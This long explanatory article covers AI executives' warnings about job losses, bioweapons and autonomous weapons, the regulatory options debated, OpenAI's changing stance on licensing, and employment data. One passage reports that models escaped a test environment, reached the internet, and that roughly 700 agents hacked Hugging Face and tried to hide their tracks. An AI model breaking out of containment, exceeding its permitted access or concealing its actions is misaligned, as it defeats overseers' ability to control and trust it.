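# AI leaders' warnings about unemployment, biological weapons and autonomous warfare as a reason for government intervention

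## The warnings and the measures governments could take

Since 2023, the heads of several artificial intelligence companies and some of the field's founding scientists have warned that AI could put large numbers of people out of work, help someone build a biological weapon and automate warfare. Many of them have asked governments to intervene, which here means any binding measure, from a duty to report data to a ban. People often confuse the question of whether the warnings justify intervention with the question of whether those who call for limits on AI do so out of concern or for commercial advantage. The two need separate answers because a warning can be right or wrong whatever the motive behind it.

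Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Laws usually define these models by the amount of computing power used to train them. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are called frontier AI companies. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

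### Who warns and who does not

The executives who warn about AI also sell it. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk heads xAI. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis stayed on after Google bought it, and Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its AI division. Their warnings vary in tone. In September 2026, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Amodei wrote of "serious" risks, Altman acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Musk cited his own 2014 post calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

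Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside most of these executives, but they have no frontier model to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is a professor in Montreal who started an AI safety nonprofit. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun. LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

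LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. He blames bad engineering for recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other firms' systems, and calls them "totally preventable". In Seoul in October, he opposed a slowdown and said that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, goes further and puts the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. He urges governments to use existing laws before they write new ones (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*), and says that those who warn about AI must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Yet only weeks earlier, Huang had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control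 (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

This camp's motives can be questioned too. Nvidia sells the kind of advanced chips that Amodei wants the United States to stop selling to China. LeCun argues that today's language models are a limited technology and that robots will need a new kind of system, which is roughly what his company, AMI Labs, hopes to build.

### The three warnings

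*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a January essay of about 20,000 words, is the fullest single statement of the warnings. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear. He thinks AI this capable could be one or two years away, or much further.

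On jobs, Amodei repeats a forecast he first made in 2025, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He agrees that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet when he wrote. He argues that earlier machines caused no lasting unemployment because workers could do more of the tasks that remained or move to other work. Threshing machines took over part of a farmer's work and made the rest more valuable, since a worker whose job is 90 percent mechanised can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth. When combine harvesters took over nearly all of the work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei fears that AI will cover so much of what people can do, and spread so quickly, that they will have few places left to move to. Economists usually reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that even if machines are better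 at everything, people can still specialise in whatever they are least bad at. He answers that if an AI is thousands of times more productive, the effort of dealing with a human could cancel the gain, and the wage might be very low anyway. In The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), Huang calls the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous", but Amodei's forecast is much narrower and covers only entry-level white-collar jobs.

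A person able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a great deal to lose, and such people rarely want to kill millions. Amodei worries that a model could guide a disturbed loner, who may have the motive but lacks the ability, through the whole process of making and releasing a biological weapon over weeks or months, much as technical support talks a customer through a repair. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's chances of success compared with other tools. By mid-2025, Amodei writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks the best objection is that few violent people have the patience for months of laboratory work. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible,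 but he thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

Amodei's third warning concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Soldiers sometimes refuse a ruler's orders to attack their own people. A drone army would remove that check and leave too few "fingers on the button". Amodei does not ask for a general ban, because he thinks democracies under attack, such as Ukraine, may need these weapons. His list of actors to worry about puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies with strong AI second and AI companies fourth. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who wants much stronger measures than Amodei does, calls the companies' placing "curious".

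The warnings now often include loss of control and cyberattacks as well as these three risks. In January Amodei discussed cyberattacks only briefly because, he argued, they kill far fewer people than a plague would. In June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed cybersecurity first among the risks that a government should test for, because an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had by then "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Over the summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that about 700 agents then hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. Safeguards had been deliberately removed for the test, and the analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed sharply about whether a worse incident is likely.

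### From data collection to bans

The table ranks measures governments could take from weakest to strongest, by how much control each gives the state over a developer's decisions.

| Measure | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Government gathers figures on how AI is spreading and what it does | Better statistics on job displacement, a request in both of Amodei's essays |
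| Transparency law | Developers must publish safety procedures and report incidents, but the state cannot block a model | SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, SB 315 in Illinois |
| Pre-deployment testing | The developer, a government body or an outside evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities before release | Mandatory third-party tests, in Amodei's June proposal |
| Power to block release | The state may stop or reverse a release after a bad result | The same proposal, for four named risks only |
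| Licensing | Nobody may train or release a model without government permission | Certification of airliners |
| Limits on pace | Companies must slow the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up | A binding version of the slowdown that Amodei urged in September 2026 |
| Ban | The state forbids a technology or a use of it | Amodei's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States |

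Licensing would require a company to get approval before releasing a model, whereas a power to block would let it release the model unless the state objected. Amodei's June essay falls between the two. He models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies airliners before they may carry passengers, but he proposes only a power to "block or deter" release when outside testers find unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or the automation of AI research. LeCun also compared AI to aircraft, saying, in 박's account, that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He and Amodei may disagree more about who should enforce the standards than about the standards themselves.

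Measures lower in the table are not always more burdensome. A ban on police use of autonomous weapons would affect almost nobody in the industry, whereas a badly drafted testing rule could burden every developer.

Amodei came to support stronger measures within a year. In January he wanted to begin with transparency laws and called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In June he wanted mandatory tests and the power to block. By September he was saying that the industry needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He attributes the June change to new evidence, arguing that legislators would have been guessing at what to regulate before the risks became clear.

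Governments would need other measures to help a clerk who loses a job. Wage insurance pays people who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new wages, which also gives them a reason to return to work early. Tax incentives can reward employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, Amodei would turn to long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the companies that profit or on capital gains. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered such remedies more newsworthy than the warnings, most of which Amodei had given before.

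### What a true warning leaves open

Intervention is justified if four conditions hold:

1. The harm is likely enough, or large enough.
2. Private actors will not prevent it by themselves.
3. A government measure would reduce it.
4. The measure is worth its cost.

Someone who accepts every word of a warning has granted the first condition and none of the others.

Biological weapons are a good test because Amodei does argue the later steps there. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block output related to bioweapons, and for some models these account for close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. A competitor that switches off its classifiers saves that money, while the danger falls on everybody. Each company therefore has a reason to switch them off, and no single company can solve the problem by running its own. This supports the second condition in a way that a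 forecast of what models will soon be able to do cannot.

The third is weaker. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* never mentions open models, and that nearly all his defences fail once powerful ones are widely available. The objection is strong, because a classifier on Anthropic's servers has no effect on a model running on someone's own machine. Measures outside AI might also achieve more. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. No federal rule required them to screen for it. He supports such a rule but sees it as a complement to safeguards on models.

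Amodei accepts much of the other side's argument about the burden of regulation. Regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until they are hard to manage, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. He draws on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety rules, where a fixed list of requirements can easily lead people to put 95 percent of their compliance effort into things that hardly matter. A legislature takes far longer to amend a statute than a company takes to rewrite its own rules.

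The critics dispute different conditions. Huang denies the first, at least for extinction, by putting the risk at zero percent. LeCun contests the second when he calls the hacking incidents preventable, but he also told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the laboratories are poorly placed to prevent such incidents, and his remark strengthens the case for outside rules more than it weakens it. Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei about the fourth. He accepts that intervention should be as surgical as possible, "provided you still do enough to get the job done", but complains that Anthropic has used the principle against bills that were already surgical.

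### Why the argument differs by risk

A bioweapon made with the help of an AI model would kill people who never bought the model or agreed to its sale. Economists call such harm to third parties a negative externality, and even people who distrust regulation usually accept it as a reason for some. Testing and blocking models would at least be aimed at preventing the harm itself.

Job loss differs from the other risks because it can accompany gains for other people. When a firm replaces ten clerks with software, its customers may pay less and its owners gain, while the clerks lose. The gains may well exceed the losses; Amodei thinks sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year is possible. Blocking the model would avoid the losses but forgo the gains. The remaining problems are how to distribute the gains and how to insure workers, who can hardly buy private cover against the disappearance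 of their occupation because an insurer would have to pay everyone at the same time. Amodei's four areas for mandatory testing do not include employment, which is consistent with this reasoning.

For autonomous warfare, the third condition is the hardest to meet, because the government that would regulate the weapons also buys and uses them, and its rivals may not adopt the same rules. Amodei therefore looks for checks outside the executive branch. He suggests that courts or a legal review panel hold an "off switch", and that developers train the systems to seek out and obey legitimate oversight instead of blindly following orders. He does not discuss whether a military would accept a weapon that a judge can turn off.

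### Terms for the argument about motive

The second question, about the speakers' interests, uses three terms. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. An entry barrier is a cost or rule that protects established firms by burdening new competitors. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere speaker would lose too much by doing it.

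Anthropic's spending on classifiers cuts into its margins, which seems to be evidence that the company believes its own warnings. But Kahn observes that many of the steps Anthropic takes against catastrophe also make its models more reliable and easier to control, which is what corporate customers want. If safety work pays for itself in this way, spending on it is weaker evidence of what a company believes. Kahn reads the January essay as both marketing and a call to action, though he doesn't think Amodei is insincere.

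## The 2023 call for licensing and the later retreat from it

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after the launch of ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall people from large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that a heavy-handed pre-release approval process would be "disastrous". In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory checks before release.

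### What Altman proposed

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman named three, as Hendrix (2023) recorded in *Transcript*. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would then audit the model against the agency's standards.

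Senator Jon Ossoff asked who would need a licence. Altman said the easiest threshold to write would be the amount of computing power used in training, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which is harder to define but more accurate. His examples were a model that can change people's beliefs or behaviour and one that could help create new biological agents.

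Small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, although he conceded that people could also do great harm with a smaller model. Nobody at the hearing asked what an agency would do if an open-weight model crossed the threshold, since revoking the developer's licence would not recall the copies.

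The proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023. The term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and Altman said that this "may take a long time". He also rejected the six-month pause in training that Musk and thousands of others had demanded in an open letter that March. OpenAI had, however, delayed the release of GPT-4 by more than six months to test it, though the testing also improved the product. Altman said that he owned no equity in the company.

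Altman's warnings that day differed from the ones Amodei gives now. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the loss of jobs his "biggest nightmare", but Altman expected better jobs to replace those that disappeared and described GPT-4 as good at "tasks, not jobs". He mentioned biological weapons only briefly, when he gave an example of a threshold. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked about drones that select their own targets, Altman replied, "I think we shouldn't allow that."

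The other witnesses did not all agree with Altman. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, supported an agency and wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. He also warned that rules only large firms could afford would keep small ones out. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted the government to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Altman was therefore asking for more than IBM wanted, so he can't have been repeating an agreed industry position.

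### The extinction statement and the charge of distraction

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed it. The statement proposed no policy, so supporters of licensing and opponents of all regulation could both sign it. Signing was evidence of what someone believed, or wanted to appear to believe, but it did not commit any company to accept a rule.

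Critics at the time made two objections, often together. Some
 said talk of extinction was marketing, since an executive who says a product might end humanity is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. Some said it drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors had made this second objection in March 2023 in response to the pause letter, pointing to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the spread of synthetic media. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Montgomery had made a milder version of the point when she told the senators that the debate about an agency should not slow down rules for "real risks right now".

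The hearing itself showed little sign of distraction. The senators asked mostly about elections, copyright, local news, privacy and children. Towards the end, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risks".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but their worry about immediate harms did not fall. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate harms than about extinction.

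This is good evidence against the claim that the public can worry about only one AI risk at a time. It is weaker evidence about legislators' time, newspaper space and research money, which are limited in a way that worry isn't and which concerned the critics at least as much. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also a much weaker exposure than months of news coverage.

The marketing objection is harder to test because sincere and cynical executives would say the same things in public. But it cannot explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google after a decade so that he could speak freely. He told *The New York Times*, which reported his departure on 1 May 2023, that a part of him regretted his life's work. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly.

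Hinton gave up a senior post and criticised the research that had made him famous, which is evidence that he believed his warnings. The sacrifice was not enormous, since he was 75 and wealthy, and he said that his age was one reason for leaving. Even so, he had much less to gain from exaggerating the power of AI than a company raising money to build it.

### The lobbying in Brussels

In June 2023, after Altman had spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that the company had worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The report drew on documents Perrigo had obtained through freedom of information requests. Most of the lobbying came before the Senate hearing, though the documents are often cited as proof that Altman said one thing in public while his company did another in private.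 Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent a seven-page white paper that September.

The draft Act set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

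The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. The approved text gave makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goals. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so the outcome cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

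It is consistent to want a licence for a future model that could help make a pathogen and not want strict duties for GPT-3. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, made the better criticism that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. Altman's remarks fit this complaint. Later in May 2023, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and then withdrew the threat. That year, he asked for rules on models that did not yet exist while resisting some that would have applied to the models he was selling.

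### "I think that would be disastrous"

Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley included licensing in a legislative framework in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it. In October, President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. By then, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

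Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about winning the AI race with China. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed the EU and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025).

Cruz's question was loaded, because the words "heavy-handed" made "no" the easy answer and the EU does not require government approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Altman could have opposed approval for most AI but still favoured a licence for the few most capable models, a distinction he had drawn carefully in 2023. Instead, he argued that American companies needed computing power, data and freedom to build products, and that people would turn to foreign products if rules held these companies back.

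Altman also opposed weaker measures. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that helps industries agree on technical standards, should set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He was nervous about the government setting standards too early and preferred to let the industry work them out first.

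He did not reject all regulation, however. When Senator Brian Schatz asked if self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. "Some policy is good," he said, but as he had learned more about how the world works he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". This fear, now his main argument, had been a caveat to his proposal two years earlier. When Welch asked him in 2023 about the dangers of creating an agency, he said it could slow American industry so much that China or another country would overtake it.

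### OpenAI's position in 2026

In June 2026, Altman still opposed licensing and was urging Congress to reject any requirement that the federal government approve models before release, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He asked for more money for testing at the Commerce Department and for government scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. A few days earlier, Trump had asked companies to submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days of testing before release. Altman's proposal would have helped the government learn more about new models without giving it the power to block their release.

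Altman's position shifted within two months. On 29 July, he met lawmakers and told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). According to a reporter's notes from the Capitol, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #179 Part 2*, he was also open to mandatory testing before deployment, though the "right version matters a lot", and thought independent auditing at the federal level made sense.

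In August, OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, a state transparency law the company had originally opposed, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. The requests included independent assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misaligned behaviour and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Alignment evaluations test whether a model acts as its developers intend. That month, Altman also said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*.

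This list includes much of the 2023 plan, such as tests before release, outside assessors and a threshold based on capabilities, but it omits the agency that could grant and revoke licences. That omission matters less if a government body decides whether a model has passed a gate, because the gate is then close to a licence. The gate is much weaker if the developer, or an auditor the developer pays, makes that decision.

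### Explaining the changes

Altman voiced concern about AI before OpenAI had anything to promote, which suggests that he meant at least some of what he said in 2023. In February 2015, ten months before the founding of OpenAI and five years before its first commercial product, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line Blumenthal later read out. In a second post, he called on governments to regulate the technology and suggested that developers should periodically show regulators what their systems could do.

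Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also made private messages public. In a May 2015 email proposing that they start an AI laboratory, Altman told Musk that it would "obviously" comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. An email is usually better evidence than testimony because its author does not expect the public to read it, but Altman may have tailored this one to Musk. He wanted Musk's backing, Musk was already known for his fear of AI, and Musk's lawyers have argued that Altman exploited that fear. The blog posts are less open to this doubt. Together, the early statements make it unlikely that Altman invented his concern to sell ChatGPT, but they do not show that he would accept a rule that hurt his company, because he had no AI company in 2015.

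A change in the political climate explains the 2025 testimony better. If companies were responding to that change, several should have moved towards the views of whoever held power at about the same time, and they did. Axios (2025) observed two months before the hearing that the leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China. Microsoft had proposed licences for highly capable models in May 2023, but at the 2025 hearing its president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman that approval requirements would slow innovation. Mowshowitz guessed, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

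Competition probably contributed to the retreat. By May 2025, more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, OpenAI had announced a $500 billion construction project with its partners, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that the American lead was small. Altman told Cruz that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Waiting several months for government approval would have hurt OpenAI far more than in 2023. But if competition were the only cause, the company would have resisted binding rules even harder in 2026, when Chinese models were stronger, and it did the opposite.

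Altman told Schatz that he had learned to fear policy, but there is little evidence that he had come to see AI as less dangerous. In 2023, he had tied the need for a licence to the approach of artificial general intelligence. In January 2025, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. By his own reasoning, the case for a licence had become more urgent.

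A changed view of the risk is a more plausible explanation for 2026. That summer, OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and agents broke into Hugging Face, and Altman became open to mandatory testing soon afterwards. But members of Congress also introduced bills in response to the incident, and OpenAI had strong reason to look cooperative after its models had caused an embarrassing breach. An executive might have made the same requests out of fear or to manage the scandal.

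Internal messages sent between the two Senate hearings would be better evidence of why Altman dropped licensing than the 2015 emails are. If his staff advised him to drop it because Congress would never pass it, that would support the political explanation. If they warned that the approval process would let Google or DeepSeek catch up, that would suggest competition was the reason. Test results that made the models look safer would suggest that he had really changed his mind about the risk. OpenAI's future conduct could also help. The company supported mandatory rules in autumn 2026, when many politicians wanted them, so that support is weak evidence of conviction. Continued support for a binding rule after the White House had turned against it, or after the rule had delayed one of OpenAI's own releases, would be much stronger evidence.

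## Job losses: the executives' forecasts and the employment data

Altman told senators in 2023 that he expected better jobs to replace the ones AI removed. In 2025, Amodei made a much more pessimistic forecast and included dates. By December 2026, economists had about eighteen months of data to compare with it.

### The forecasts and their deadlines

In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. That period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. It might be hard to disprove even then, because Amodei said "could" and gave no probability.

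Suleyman made a more definite forecast in an interview that the Financial Times published on 11 February 2026. He said that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. The longer quotation in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* makes clear that he was talking about tasks, though Fortune (2026) took him to mean that law and business graduates would have poor job prospects. An accountant whose software prepares every tax return may still have a job checking the returns and dealing with clients. Testing the forecast in 2027 will therefore mean looking at what software does in offices, since the employment figures could stay the same whether he was right or wrong.

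Amodei's emphasis has shifted since the interview, as Lichtenberg (2026) showed in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 Amodei stressed the hopeful point behind his threshing-machine example, that workers do more of whatever machines leave to them. A month later he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In September Anthropic published scenarios for three levels of disruption, from which Jassem (2026) took the headline figure in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. One in five of all white-collar jobs is not directly comparable with half of the entry-level ones, so it is hard to tell whether the company has become more pessimistic.

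Huang dismisses talk of mass job losses, and some economists agree with him about the present, though not always about the future. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, and that he did not expect it to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo asked in June, "where is the AI jobs crisis?" Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, argued in a 2024 paper that AI would raise productivity only modestly, which would make mass displacement unlikely, but he wrote it before AI agents could finish a day's programming by themselves.

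### How many people the forecast involves

The US labour force, which includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one, is roughly 170 million people. HRD America reported in December that the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, or about 6.8 million people. A rate of 10 percent would mean 17 million unemployed, about 10 million more than in November, and a rate of 20 percent would mean 34 million, about 27 million more.

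U.S. unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and came close to 15 percent for a month during the pandemic. The top of Amodei's range is nearer to the 25 percent that Gizmodo gives for 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression.

Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would probably not by itself raise unemployment to the forecast 10 to 20 percent. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a count of about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group. If a third of them are entry-level, losing half of those would eliminate about 5 million jobs and add about 3 percentage points to unemployment, even if nobody who lost one found other work. Unemployment of 10 percent would require losses equal to almost a third of all white-collar jobs on this count, and 20 percent would require losses equal to 85 percent.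 A broader definition of white-collar work would lower these shares, but 20 percent unemployment would probably still require AI to displace experienced or manual workers as well, or the first losses to cause a recession because people without wages spend less.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence for Amodei's view comes from ADP, which handles the pay of roughly one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's monthly records to track employment among people aged 22 to 25, comparing occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones.

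The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses data through June. It found that employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. That gap includes both a decline in the exposed group's employment and growth that the group missed, so it does not mean that one in five of these workers lost a job. For example, if both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at about 89.

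The gap is growing. By the same measure, it was 15 percent in the July 2025 data, according to the economists' summary in The Living Library. (The 16 percent in their November 2025 version isn't comparable, because that calculation removed shocks to individual firms.) Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace human work, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist.

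That last pattern is easier to explain by AI than by a general slump in hiring. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, while other critics blamed overhiring by technology companies or remote work. Brynjolfsson told the magazine, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." He and his colleagues found that the gap persisted when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they controlled for exposure to interest rates and for remote work.

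They also report weaknesses in their result. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the groups were already diverging before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They call the findings early indicators and do not claim to have measured an effect of AI.

The education problem may be the most serious, because young graduates were losing ground long before ChatGPT. Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that the rate at which graduates find jobs has fallen for decades (summarised in All4Ed, 2026). Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, says in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* that the number of young people with degrees is growing faster than demand for them, though he also blames automation. Such a long decline could explain part of the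 gap, but it cannot easily explain why the gap grew by four points in eleven months.

Timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year, so chatbots cannot explain any drop in hiring before then.

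### The search for a wider effect

The Budget Lab at Yale studies whether AI has changed the mix of jobs Americans do. Its researchers reasoned that large-scale automation by AI would reduce the share of people working in the most exposed occupations. In a 2025 article for Brookings, they reported that the mix had stayed broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In an early 2026 report quoted by Fortune (2026), they called fears about AI's effect on today's labour market "largely speculative". Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* says that in June 2026 they found a modest effect on employment, and that people in exposed occupations were neither changing occupation more often nor staying unemployed longer.

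This is compatible with the payroll study, which also found no displacement across the whole economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force. If firms keep their experienced programmers and hire fewer beginners, programmers' share of national employment will hardly change.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used the government's monthly household survey to examine recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when many had just started looking for work. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this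 broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

Their result is strong evidence against the claim that AI is already leaving a generation of graduates without work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI is closing off particular careers, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed. That graduate would appear in ADP's records as a young worker in a less exposed occupation, which would widen the gap that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues measured.

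AI could also harm workers by holding down their pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent relative to less exposed ones, but there was no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, by contrast, found changes in employment but none in base pay. In Edlich and Slok's study, the effect on wages was strongest among service workers and the lowest earners, and there was none among the top earners. If AI caused the slower wage growth, it has so far harmed different people from the office workers in Amodei's forecast.

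### How weak hiring can hide behind low unemployment

If ten people leave a 100-person firm in a year and it replaces only five, it shrinks to 95 employees without dismissing anyone. The reduction doesn't appear in benefit claims by laid-off workers or in news reports of job cuts. The five people the firm would have hired may take worse jobs, stay at university or give up looking, and in each case they don't count as unemployed. Axios described much the same sequence in its 2025 account of Amodei's fears, in which companies first stop opening or refilling positions and only later replace existing staff.

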